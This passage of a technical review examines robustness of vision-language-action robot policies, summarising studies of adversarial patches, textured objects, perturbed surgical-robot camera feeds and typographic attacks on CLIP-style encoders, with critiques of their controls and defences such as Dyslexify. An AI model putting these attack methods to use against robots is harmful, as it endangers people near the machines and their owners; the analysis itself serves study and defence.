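A policy that can recover does far better. If a mistake never costs more than $u$ steps in total, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. With $u=5$, that is 5 steps out of 100. The catch is that $\varepsilon$ must now be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, including those that follow its mistakes. Demonstrations by a skilled person contain few of these. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) offers a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an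 expert labels the situations it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on the enlarged data. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in one video game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

Distribution shift makes the problem worse by raising the error rate from the start. If blurred images raised the error rate from 1% to 3% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error would fall from 37% to 5%. An encoder test that found only two more errors per hundred images would give little warning of such a large drop.

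Counting errors makes sense when a policy picks from a short list of actions, but robot movements are continuous and never match the demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead studies how far an imitator drifts. Even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially quickly, a smooth, deterministic imitator can have an error in use that is exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on the demonstrations. This holds for any algorithm that learns only from the expert's data.

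If the gap between the arm and the demonstrated path grows exponentially, by 5% at each step, a gap of 1 millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps. If it shrank by 5% instead, it would soon be negligible. A stable system shrinks such gaps when the expert is in control, but the imitator may respond to them wrongly because smooth demonstrations contain few examples of how to correct them.

According to Simchowitz and colleagues, the result does not apply if the expert's data are spread widely enough, or if the imitator is not smooth, uses more than the current state, or acts with randomness that depends strongly on the situation. They argue that these exceptions help explain two popular designs, action chunking and diffusion. In action chunking, which OpenVLA-OFT uses, the policy makes several movements before its next observation. Diffusion is related to the flow matching used in the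 π models. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so many real tasks will be easier.

The LIBERO-Plus test that comes closest to measuring recovery starts the arm in an unusual pose, away from the demonstrated paths. Newer policies do much better on this test, which suggests that they recover better. But compounding error doesn't explain all of the losses. *SimpleMemVLA* allows up to 520 steps per task in the Long suite and 300 in the Goal suite, and its policy lost 21.9 points on Long and 23.0 on Goal. If the losses came only from errors accumulating over time, the policy should have lost much more on Long.

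### Whether the image encoder is to blame

There is some reason to doubt that the encoder explains why robots fail in changed scenes, although CLIP-style encoders cope well with some natural shifts and badly with others. OpenVLA, UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT all descend from Prismatic, which uses SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, yet they scored 19.3%, 25.3% and 76.7% under noise. This is only indirect evidence, because robot training has changed their encoders in different ways and OpenVLA-OFT has the extra camera.

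In a more direct test, Li and colleagues moved the simulated robot's base but left the table, objects and outside camera in place. The outside camera's picture changed only where the arm was, although the wrist camera's view changed as well. π0.5's success rate still fell from 96.0% to 74.0% at the largest shift. Correcting the robot's position readings, movements and starting pose brought it back to 91.0% without retraining or changing the encoder, so the failure was mainly in the learned link between picture and movement.

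The same correction for moved cameras raised π0.5's score on LIBERO-Plus from 62.5% to 89.4%, also without retraining. This is weaker evidence against the encoder, because the method redraws the image from the original camera's viewpoint, which restores the geometry but also gives the encoder a familiar image.

An experiment in *One View, One Action* (2026) again suggests that geometry matters. Its policy can express the same intended movement relative to either the outside camera or the wrist. With camera-relative movements, the policy succeeded 50.2% of the time when the camera was moved and 80.3% when the robot started in an unusual pose. With wrist-relative movements, the rates were 70.0% and 58.8%. The choice of coordinates determined which change did more harm, although the wrist version was also worse on ordinary LIBERO, at 83.4% against 96.4%.

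In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed only the action head, the last part of the policy, which turns internal representations into movements. Their action head predicts a local set of axes suited to the movement, then describes the movement along those axes. The policy scored 69.7% with a moved camera and 66.0% with unusual starting poses, compared with 59.7% and 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT. The OpenVLA-OFT figures come from Fei and colleagues' original experiment rather than a rerun, so differences in testing may explain part of the gap.

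In June 2026, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, blamed the way the VLM's signal reaches the action module. They trained policies on a real arm with two pairs of skill and object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. Then they swapped the pairs, for example by asking the arm to rotate the banana. π0.5 scored 95.8% of the available points on the original pairs but 38.2% on the swapped ones. The VLM recognised the right object, but the action module had tied each object to one movement, so the arm went to the object and then usually repeated the movement it had practised with it.

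Tsagkas and colleagues' own policy, w²VLA, feeds the object's location and the name of the skill into the action module separately. It scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs. This is good evidence that the way information reaches the action module matters for combining skills and objects in new ways. However, each pair had only 16 demonstrations and six test runs per policy, and the experiment did not test changed images.

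On LIBERO-Plus, the same design's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved. The researchers took the object's location directly from the simulator for this test, because some LIBERO objects do not look like their names. The policy was therefore given the object's exact position in the picture and still reached for the wrong place. Better recognition or routing could not have fixed this, because the action module had learned to convert positions in the picture into movements for only one camera view. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest giving the location in three-dimensional coordinates instead. Their policy lost only 0.5 points under noise, but that figure probably overstates the design's robustness, because blur does not affect locations taken from a simulator.

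Robustness also depends on how a policy is trained, not just on its pretrained encoder. Yu and colleagues compared policies with the same architecture, data and training budget but different training objectives. A policy trained only to predict actions scored 61.35% on their subset of LIBERO-Plus, while one also trained to predict the internal representation of a later camera frame scored 79.95%. The extra objective changes both the visual backbone and the rest of the policy, so we can't tell from this comparison which part improved. But the 18.6-point gap does show that the choice of pretrained model doesn't determine the score by itself. With the same kind of training, a policy built on DINOv2 scored 70.39% and one built on the VLM Qwen3.5-2B scored 81.14%, though Yu and colleagues caution that these two also differ in architecture.

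When policies fail on displaced objects, the failures look more like the result of memorised positions than of poor recognition. *StellaVLA* (2026) gives its policy a structured demonstration to follow while it works. Its success rate was 23.5 points higher than that of a similar policy without a demonstration when the camera moved, but only 0.1 points higher when the layout changed. The paper's explanation for the small gain is that the demonstration describes where objects stood in another scene. Policies that do well on LIBERO also do much worse on LIBERO-PRO, a related benchmark that changes objects, starting positions, instructions and goals. Zhang and colleagues report overall LIBERO-PRO scores of 23.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, 53.3% for π0.5 and 63.3% for ConsisX, all of which exceed 96% on the original tasks.

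The encoder is a more likely cause of failure under blur and fog, which remove detail without moving anything, though other parts of the policy also contribute. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reduced the influence of image regions that seemed irrelevant to the instruction, and noise was among the categories that improved most clearly. The total for OpenVLA-OFT rose only from 69.6% to 72.6%, so distraction by irrelevant regions is probably a small part of the problem. Training on altered scenes helped more, raising a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 78.6% to 89.3% under noise, but it updated the whole policy at once. Isolating the encoder's role would require blurring the images, repairing only the encoder's output, and checking whether the arm succeeds again.

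## Adversarial patches and objects in front of a robot

An attacker who cannot reach a robot's software can still put something in front of its camera. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Taowen Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) used coloured patches to make OpenVLA fail almost every simulated task. Other teams have since made such attacks work with less knowledge of the policy, and several have tested printed patterns against real robot arms.

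Most of these studies report an attack success rate that counts every failed task, including those the robot would have failed without the attack. A high rate also doesn't mean that the attacker controlled the arm. If the task is to put a mug in the sink, the attack counts as a success whether the robot freezes above the mug or sweeps it onto the floor.

### Larger errors, wrong directions and chosen actions

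OpenVLA picks each of its seven action numbers from 256 bins, much as a classifier picks a label. A standard attack on a classifier accepts any wrong label, but here the neighbouring bin is almost as good as the right one. Taowen Wang and colleagues therefore wrote three objectives that take the movement itself into account:

- **Larger errors:** for each number, the patch pushes the model's prediction towards whichever end of the range is farther from the right value. If the range is −2 to +2 centimetres and the hand should shift by +0.5, the patch pushes towards −2.
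- **Wrong direction:** the patch treats the three position numbers together as an arrow and turns it away from the right direction.
- **Chosen action:** the attacker picks the value. In the experiments it was zero, which should stop the hand from moving along, or turning about, the chosen axes.

All three require OpenVLA's weights, because the attacker computes the patch by following gradients, as in the attacks on CLIP encoders.

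They scored the patches in two ways. The failure rate is the share of runs that don't complete the task within a step limit. The normalized action discrepancy (NAD) compares the model's output $\hat a_i$ with the right value $a_i$ for each of the $I$ attacked numbers:

$$\mathrm{NAD}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\frac{|\hat a_i-a_i|}{d_i^{\max}}$$

Here $d_i^{\max}$ is the largest error that the range allows. If the correct value is +0.5 centimetres, the farthest possible output is −2, so $d^{\max}$ is 2.5. An output of −0.1 gives an error of 0.6 and an NAD of 24%. An output in the bin next to the correct one gives an NAD of 0.6%.

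The table shows results for patches aimed at the three position numbers. The failure rates are averages over LIBERO's four suites, with 500 runs in each.

| Patch | Failures, patch made from simulated data (%) | NAD (%) | Failures, patch made from real-world data (%) | NAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5 | not reported | 23.5 | not reported |
| Random noise | 28.3 | not reported | 28.3 | not reported |
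| Any wrong bin (standard attack) | 99.5 | 11.4 | 78.8 | 23.8 |
| Larger errors | 100 | 17.9 | 100 | 27.7 |
| Wrong direction | 89.7 | 14.5 | 70.7 | 26.9 |
| Chosen action (zero) | 100 | not reported | 86.6 | not reported |

The wrong-direction patch caused larger action errors than the standard attack but fewer failures, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how violently the arm moves. The paper gives no NAD for the unattacked policy. OpenVLA's predictions never match the recorded actions exactly, so some of the 11 to 28% NAD would be there without any patch.

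The chosen-action results come closest to testing whether an attacker can control the robot, but they too are failure rates. With patches made from simulated data, trying to stop one of the hand's three rotations caused failures in 67.6% of runs, compared with at least 99.3% for trying to stop movement along any one of the three position axes. The researchers explain that the arm can often do without that rotation. An attacker might therefore control the rotation perfectly and the robot could still finish its task. The researchers show example paths in which the hand moved less along the attacked axis, but they don't report how often the arm did what the attacker intended.

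### From recorded pictures to a real arm

The right-hand columns of the table show results from simulation, not from real robots. Taowen Wang and colleagues computed the patches in these columns on the original OpenVLA, using recorded pictures of real robots, and then tested them on four versions of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO. The experiment therefore tests transfer within one family of models. The larger-errors patch transferred completely, even though both the weights and the pictures had changed.

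Their hardware test used a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects, the larger-errors patch reached an attack success rate of just over 43%, and the arm moved erratically when the attack worked. The main text gives no failure rate for the same arm without the patch, so if the 43% counts all failures, much of it could be ordinary failure. When a later team ran OpenVLA without a patch, on a different arm and different tasks, it failed 28% of the time on one task and 42% on another.

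### Attacking the encoder without the action module

In October 2025, Xu, Koh and colleagues showed in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* that access to a robot's image encoder can be enough to attack the robot. The attacker doesn't need access to the language model, or any information about the arm or how the robot turns images into movement. The attacker designs a patch to make the embeddings of the image's small squares differ as much as possible from what they would be without it, and to change how closely those embeddings match the embeddings of the instruction's words.

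In simulation, OpenVLA failed every run with this patch in view. Taowen Wang and colleagues' two untargeted attacks, which use the whole model, caused an average failure rate of about 97% in the same tests. An attacker therefore gains little by using more of OpenVLA than its encoder. Two policies that also use a wrist camera failed less often with the patch, OpenVLA-OFT in 64.8% of runs and π0 in 46.1%.

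"Model-agnostic" here means that the method works for any policy with an accessible encoder. Xu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each policy, using that policy's own encoder. They didn't test whether a patch made for one policy would work on another, whether a patch could make the arm move in a chosen way, or whether the attack works on a physical robot.

The patches looked like pieces of robot arm, as Taowen Wang and colleagues had also noticed in theirs. Both teams suspect this is a side effect of training. Nearly all of OpenVLA's training pictures include a robot arm, so its encoder may respond too strongly to anything arm-shaped. Xu and colleagues add that π0 saw wrist-camera pictures from the start of its robot training, while OpenVLA-OFT saw them only in fine-tuning. That could plausibly explain why π0 resisted the patches better, but the two policies also differ in many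 other ways.

Having the victim's encoder is still a lot of access. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, compute a patch on one policy and use it on others. They found that one linear map predicts about 65% of the variance in one policy's visual features from another's, and built an argument for transfer on this. Let $\Delta z$ be the patch's effect on the features of the policy used for practice, and $\Delta g$ its effect on the target's features. If a matrix $A$ maps one set of features to the other, with a leftover error that changes by at most $\varepsilon$, then

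$$\|\Delta g\|\ge\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the factor by which $A$ shrinks the direction it shrinks most. If the patch shifts the first policy's features by 10, $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.2 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the target's features must shift by at least 1. With $\sigma_{\min}$ at 0.05, the right-hand side is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. Maps between spaces with thousands of dimensions often shrink some directions almost to zero, so the inequality is better read as a reason to make $\Delta z$ large than as a promise of transfer. It also concerns features only, and a shift in features need not make the arm fail.

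Lu and colleagues report that their patches transferred consistently across models, tasks and viewpoints, including on physical robots. A rival team reran the work and got much less favourable results, as the comparison of controls below shows.

### A patch made from the first frames

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues, June 2026) studies an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of a run. The attacker must then leave one fixed patch in place for the rest of the run, which can last several hundred steps. The method places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is strongest. The patch's pattern draws attention away from the objects named in the instruction and changes the path of the robot's hand.

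With 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail 81.0% of simulated runs on average, compared with 58.7% with 10 frames. The older larger-errors attack reached about 59% with 30 frames and the same number of optimisation steps, far below the 100% it reached with plenty of data and time. Partial knowledge therefore weakens an attack, but only modestly when the attack is designed for it.

The paper doesn't report how often the policy fails without an attack in these simulated tests, and its baseline seems unusual. Only 12.0% of runs on the Long suite failed under the older attack with 10 frames, whereas Taowen Wang and colleagues found that OpenVLA fails 46.3% of Long runs with no patch. The later team may have counted only runs that the policy would normally complete, but the paper defines the attack's success rate as the share of all runs that fail. Until this is clear, its rates are hard to compare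 with those from other studies.

The hardware test is stronger. OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE arm with one overhead camera. The researchers printed the patch 18 centimetres square and mounted it on a rigid support facing the camera. The arm had two tasks, putting a bottle into a pot and moving a toy tiger between bowls, and it attempted each one 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. The patch cut the success rate from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second.

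Chance can't explain drops of 60 and 50 points over that many trials. The board might explain part of them, since only the attacked condition had a large unfamiliar object in the picture. Testing an equally large board with an ordinary photograph on it would have separated the board's effect from the pattern's. In simulation, random-noise patches lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 5 points in Taowen Wang and colleagues' tests and by 21 in Xu and colleagues'. If the board alone caused a drop of 21 points, the pattern would still account for most of the drop in each case.

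Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call the attacker's access "gray-box", but their method uses the model's attention maps and gradients, so in practice the attacker needs the weights.

### What an ordinary picture does to the same policy

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their method, DURA, uses an image generator to gradually alter a normal picture so that it still looks natural but steers the policy towards an action the attacker chose. One version uses the policy's weights, and the other uses only the actions the policy returns when given pictures and instructions.

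Their main result is an attack success rate of 79.3 to 100%, where "success" again means that the robot failed its task. But OpenVLA already fails in 23.5% of runs with no attack and in 39.5% with an unaltered picture in view, and those failures would also count as successful attacks.

A fairer figure is the share of runs lost to the pattern, out of those that would have succeeded with an ordinary patch in view. If $F$ is a failure rate, this share is

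$$L=\frac{F_{\text{attack}}-F_{\text{ordinary}}}{1-F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The last column of the table gives $L$, which the studies themselves don't report. All rows are averages over the four simulated LIBERO suites.

| Attack and policy | No patch, failures (%) | Ordinary or random patch (%) | Attack (%) | Runs lost to the pattern, $L$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taowen Wang and colleagues, larger errors, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 28.3 | 100 | 100 |
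| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 59 |
| Xu and colleagues, π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 33 |
| Han and colleagues, black-box, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 86.0 | 77 |
| Han and colleagues, black-box, π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Older chosen-action attack, adapted to black-box use, OpenVLA | 23.5 | 39.5 | 42.3 | 5 |
| Lu and colleagues' transferred patch, rerun by Han and colleagues, π0-FAST | 14.5 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 7 |

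The strongest attacks still have large effects after this correction, but the effects in the last two rows nearly disappear. Reporting only "42.3% attack success" for the older method would be misleading, because its patch had barely more effect than a sticker. The result for Lu and colleagues' patch deserves some caution, because Han and colleagues were testing a competing method and say little about how they made the patch. It's still the only figure here that compares a transferred patch with an ordinary one on the same policy.

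The control results also differ. OpenVLA's reported failure rate is about the same everywhere without a patch, but with a meaningless patch it is 28.3%, 39.5% or 46.7%. Placement is a likely reason. Taowen Wang and colleagues chose spots where the patch covered neither the objects nor the robot, whereas Xu and colleagues admit that theirs may sometimes have hidden something important. Each attack therefore needs a control patch of the same size in the same place. Han and colleagues report an unpatched failure rate of 23.5%, and their figure for every suite matches Taowen Wang and colleagues', so they probably copied the figures instead of running the unpatched policy again.

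A robot can fail its task without the attacker controlling it, so Han and colleagues measured control separately. Their "attack precision" is the share of steps at which the robot performs the attacker's chosen action, such as staying still. It averaged 82.0% when they used OpenVLA's weights, 67.3% when they only observed its actions, and 25.0% with no patch. The last figure is high because a working arm often pauses. They conclude that the patch's pattern, not just its presence, caused the freezing, but they compared it only with no patch. An ordinary picture that confuses the policy might also make the robot pause, and nobody measured how much.

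On a real Franka arm, the attacker's chosen action occurred only while the printed patch was in view. The arm was moving a slice of bread to a basket and stopped when a researcher put the patch in view of its one fixed camera. It resumed when the patch was removed and stopped again when the patch was put back. In another test, the arm moved forward when it shouldn't have. Adding and removing the patch within one run rules out many other explanations, such as a badly placed slice of bread. But the paper shows only one task and doesn't report the number of trials, so it doesn't establish how reliably the patch works. It also doesn't test whether an ordinary picture in the same spot would have the same effect.

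### Patterned balls and textured objects

A flat patch looks different from every angle, and someone may turn it over or knock it down. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead put the pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 centimetres. They optimised one texture against two policies, π0 and RDT, using only the policies' outputs. RDT is a policy for two-armed robots that generates movements by diffusion. The optimisation ran in a simulator and took about a week.

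The researchers tested the ball on 13 simulated tasks. In tidy scenes, average success fell from 77% to 37% for π0 and from 60% to 27% for RDT. In cluttered scenes with varied lighting, it fell from 36% to 2% for π0 and from 33% to 2% for RDT. The attack was black-box, but the researchers optimised the texture on the same policies they attacked, so these results don't show transfer to other policies. The attack made the robot's hand stray from its normal path without steering it towards a chosen action.

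The study reports no test with a plain ball, which would have been an easy way to check whether the textured ball's effect came mostly from its texture. This is more likely given that the cluttered scenes already contained irrelevant objects before the ball was added, and that extra objects barely affected π0 in LIBERO-Plus.

On a real two-armed Aloha robot, the printed ball lowered average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. The paper reports each real drop as a percentage of the simulated one, and all ten combinations of task and policy fall in a surprisingly narrow range, between 79% and 84%. It doesn't state how many real trials were run, but even with 100 per success rate, chance alone should typically move these ratios by 15 points or more. The ball plausibly lowers success on the real robot, but the close agreement between the ratios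 needs independent replication.

Other teams have put the pattern on the object the robot is supposed to handle. The robot has to look at that object, and the pattern moves with it. Robot simulators don't let a gradient flow from the policy's action back to an object's colours, so Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, drew the object with a second program that allows this, matched its position and lighting to the simulator, and pasted it into the scene. Their optimisation gives most weight to moments when the view changes abruptly, such as a grasp. They report failure rates of up to 96.7%, and they tested the attack on a real robot as well as in simulation. Plain colour changes and random noise on the object did much less harm.

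That 96.7% is a maximum, and the attacker had the policy's weights. *UniTexture* (2026) seeks a single texture that works on an object across many tasks. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) addresses the hardest case for a flat patch, a camera on the gripper that sees the object from constantly changing angles. Both papers also assume white-box access to the policy.

### Surgical robots that fail without following the attacker

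*Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) most clearly distinguishes attacks that make a task fail from attacks that direct the arm. The attacks alter the camera image before it reaches the policy, without placing anything in the scene. The attacker has the policy's weights and access to the video feed, which is far more than a visitor with a printed patch would have.

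The experiment consisted of 560 trials on a da Vinci research robot with artificial tissue, ten for each combination of task, policy and attack. The robot had to remove a fragment from a wound (debridement) or push a needle through the tissue. The three policies were π0 and two imitation-learning policies without a language model, ACT and Diffusion Policy.

The policies succeeded in 72% of trials on average when they were not attacked. Random noise about as faint as the attacks, which is a proper control, lowered this only slightly, to 67%. One fixed perturbation, computed in advance and designed only to disrupt, lowered it to 28%, and perturbations computed afresh for each picture lowered it to zero. The comparison shows the difference between average and worst-case changes on real hardware. But the fresh perturbations took about three to five seconds per picture for π0 and Diffusion Policy,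 which is too slow for a robot in motion. A small network trained to produce perturbations took under 20 milliseconds and was as destructive, but its changes were more visible and resembled shifts in lighting.

Jin and colleagues then tried to steer a particular joint in a chosen direction. Tasks failed almost as often as before, but the steering was weak. Perturbations computed for each picture cut the success rate to 3%, yet they changed the targeted joint's movement by only −1.1% to +0.8% of its original size, and in four of the six cases the change was in the wrong direction. The trained network did better, with shifts of 1.9 to 4.6% in debridement and 0.2 to 0.7% in suturing. Small shifts can add up over many steps, and the team shows examples where they did. Still, the success rates alone would overstate how much control the attackers had.

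Making a robot fail at its task can be harmful by itself. Some attacked policies overshot abruptly, and in suturing the errors sometimes snapped the needle. If the task were putting a mug in a sink, the same loss of accuracy might only mean that the mug doesn't get there.

*AdvEDM* attacks VLMs that plan a robot's actions. It argues that attacks which scramble most of an image often make the planner produce invalid output, which never reaches the motors. Its method instead removes or adds one object in what the model perceives and leaves the rest unchanged, so that the planner makes a valid but wrong decision. For example, a planner that no longer perceives a glass beside a mug could move the arm into the glass.

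### Weights, queries and fine-tuned copies

The strongest and most consistent results come from attacks that use the target policy's weights. An attacker can get these weights if a robot runs OpenVLA or π0 unchanged, because both are public. But most owners would fine-tune the policy on their own robot and keep the new weights private.

Patches made for one model seem to keep much of their effect on fine-tuned versions of it. Taowen Wang and colleagues' larger-errors patch, made on the original OpenVLA, caused failures at least as often on four fine-tuned versions, although the failure rate for their wrong-direction patch fell from 89.7% to 70.7%. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that language models fine-tuned from the same original keep similar internal representations. Lu and colleagues, however, write that the success of such patches drops sharply on fine-tuned variants and unfamiliar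 architectures. Both may be right, since OpenVLA is unusually fragile. It was also among the weakest policies under ordinary blur and changed lighting.

Evidence on whether attacks transfer between model families is limited and mixed. The result on π0-FAST is disputed. Jin and colleagues moved two attacks, neither of them a patch, from ACT to π0 on the suturing task. The fixed perturbation transferred poorly, but the trained network still disrupted π0. None of these teams started from the public SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders alone, which are all an attacker would have if the robot's maker had published nothing else.

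An attacker who queries the policy doesn't need its weights, but does need access to a running copy. Han and colleagues' attack uses about 200,000 queries per patch by default. With a sixteenth as many, the robot's failure rate under attack fell from 100% to 49% in the same test. A company that offers its robot policy over the internet could notice 200,000 queries, but it could do nothing about an attacker who owns the same robot.

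*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) first records how often each model recommends an unsafe action on a road without a patch, then adds each patch to the same road and tests it on the other models. Robot-arm studies could copy this procedure.

### Placement and the number of cameras

To work, a patch has to be in view, large enough and in a useful place. In Han and colleagues' white-box tests, patches covering up to 1% of the picture had a modest effect, while those covering 5% caused failure 99% of the time. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues found that using the model's attention to choose where to put the patch worked better than placing it at random. Their physical patch was also held firmly on a stand and faced the camera, which a passer-by might not be able to arrange. A larger object may not always work better. In Yang and colleagues'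 tests, a ball with a 5-centimetre radius did less damage than one with a 3-centimetre radius, because the larger ball often extended past the edge of the picture.

In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried patches on the robot's arm and on objects in the scene. They had full access to the model, OpenVLA, and ran it in simulation. A patch on the arm would stay in view wherever the arm went, but someone would have to attach it to the robot.

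Extra cameras help the defender somewhat. Yang and colleagues' ball reduced π0's success in tidy scenes by 39.9 points when all three cameras could see it, but by 18.6 when only one could. Success fell more when the ball was visible to the wrist cameras (21.3 points) than when it was visible to the overhead camera alone (14.9 points), which fits the earlier evidence that several policies rely heavily on the wrist view.

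Xu and colleagues' results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 probably overstate the danger to robots with two cameras. They pasted a different patch into each camera's image because they couldn't work out how one object would look from both positions. A real patch on a counter would appear at different sizes and angles in the two views, and would leave the wrist camera's view whenever the hand turned away.

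The physical tests on the UR10e, ROKAE and Franka arms avoided this difficulty because each used a single fixed camera. The Aloha test is the only one of the four that used several cameras, and the only one whose numbers look too regular.

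## Printed labels and written commands in the robot's view

An attacker needs only a pen to write on a sticky note, whereas an adversarial patch takes a lot of computing and works best when the attacker has the model's weights. In a typographic attack, a written word changes how the image encoder identifies an object. A written command acts on the language model instead, which may follow it as if the robot's owner had typed it.

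### Words that outweigh the object

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described typographic attacks on CLIP. Iranmanesh and Liu recount that a handwritten label on an object made CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named. CLIP learned from captions that often repeat the words in a picture, so the writing probably competes with evidence from the object's shape.

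Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested the effect with 1,162 photographs. Nine people used their phones to photograph everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The researchers also made a second version of every photograph, with the word covered but the note left in place, so any loss of accuracy must come from the writing. Many patch studies lack such a control.

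The test covered 99 encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP. Each had to choose between the object's name and the written word, so guessing would score 50%. The written words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it usually chose the written word. When shown a clock beside the word "taxi", one model gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6%. If that model multiplied cosine similarities by 100, as CLIP usually does, "taxi" led "clock" by only 0.02 before the multiplication.

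The attacker's word was always one of the two possible answers. A robot that chooses among kitchen objects can't answer "taxi", so an attacker has to know roughly which names the robot considers.

Ten models with the same architecture but different training images scored between 68.4% and 91.8% on the photographs with words. Part of this gap came from a common way of cleaning web data, which keeps only the image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scores as well matched. A model trained on a collection filtered this way scored 71.2%, compared with 88.7% for one trained on the unfiltered collection. The filter probably favours pictures whose captions repeat the words shown in them. Encoders that cut the image into smaller squares were also generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can read smaller writing. The number of parameters had no clear effect.

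### How much the language model corrects

Westerhoff and colleagues gave the same photographs to models that answer in text, as a multiple-choice question with the same two options.

| Model | Note with the word covered (%) | Note with the word visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels), encoder only | 99.2 | 33.9 |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16), encoder only | 99.2 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9 | 58.0 |
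| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.2 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 97.4 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 96.8 |

Both LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, yet the larger one gets most of the pictures right, so a strong language model can evidently make up for much of the encoder's weakness. A better encoder alone may not help. Westerhoff and colleagues replaced LLaVA's encoder with one that had done better in their test and found no clear gain in robustness.

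These results suggest that robots that run small models are more at risk. Physical Intelligence, for example, built one of its VLA models on Gemma 3, and the smallest Gemma 3 in the table lost 39 points. But the test did not include any robot policies, and training on robot data may change how a model responds to writing.

### The attention heads that carry written words

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how a written word gets into CLIP's embedding. CLIP's image encoder keeps one vector for each square of the image and an extra one called the class token. In each layer, several attention heads add information from the squares to the class token, and each head sets how much comes from each square. After the last layer, the class token becomes the image's embedding.

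The researchers trained simple classifiers to name the written word from the class token after each layer. These classifiers did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and were more than 99% accurate at the end. Information about the object built up gradually instead. This suggested that a few late heads bring in the writing. To find them, Hufe and colleagues added text at a known place in 10,000 photographs and scored each head by the share of its attention that went there. For one image, the score is

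$$T=\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}}A_t}{\sum_{t}A_t}$$

where $A_t$ is the attention that the head gives to square $t$. A head might give 0.49 of its attention to squares with text, 0.21 to other squares and the remaining 0.30 to the class token itself. Its score would be 0.49/0.70, or 0.7.

Most attention heads showed no preference for text, but a few, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest. Misleading words had less effect when the researchers forced these heads to attend to the class token instead of the image, and more effect when they forced them to attend more to the image. This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors and don't just respond to text.

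The defence, Dyslexify, switches these heads off. It goes through them from the highest score down and removes a head's contribution to the class token if that raises accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a percentage point. It removed only 8 of 144 heads in the smallest encoder and 26 of 576 in the largest.

Hufe and colleagues compared this with a simpler defence, in which separate software finds and blurs any text before the picture reaches CLIP. They also measured how well the altered encoders could still recognise words by having them pick the right word from a short list.

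| Encoder, smallest to largest | Misleading word in picture, no defence (%) | Heads removed | Text blurred | Word recognition, no defence (%) | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

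Blurring protected every encoder better than removing heads did, but it has to run on every picture, whereas heads only have to be removed once. Both defences barely changed accuracy on ordinary pictures, but those pictures rarely require reading, so they are a poor test of what the defences impair. Removing heads lowered word recognition by 12 to 31 points in this test. Hufe and colleagues accept that the altered models are unsuitable for tasks that depend on text.

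Dyslexify also protects only the class token. VLMs such as LLaVA use the vectors for the image squares, as does OpenVLA, so a written word could still reach their language models. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore delete all output from the text-reading heads in the encoders of larger VLMs. They report substantial gains in answering questions about pictures that contain misleading words.

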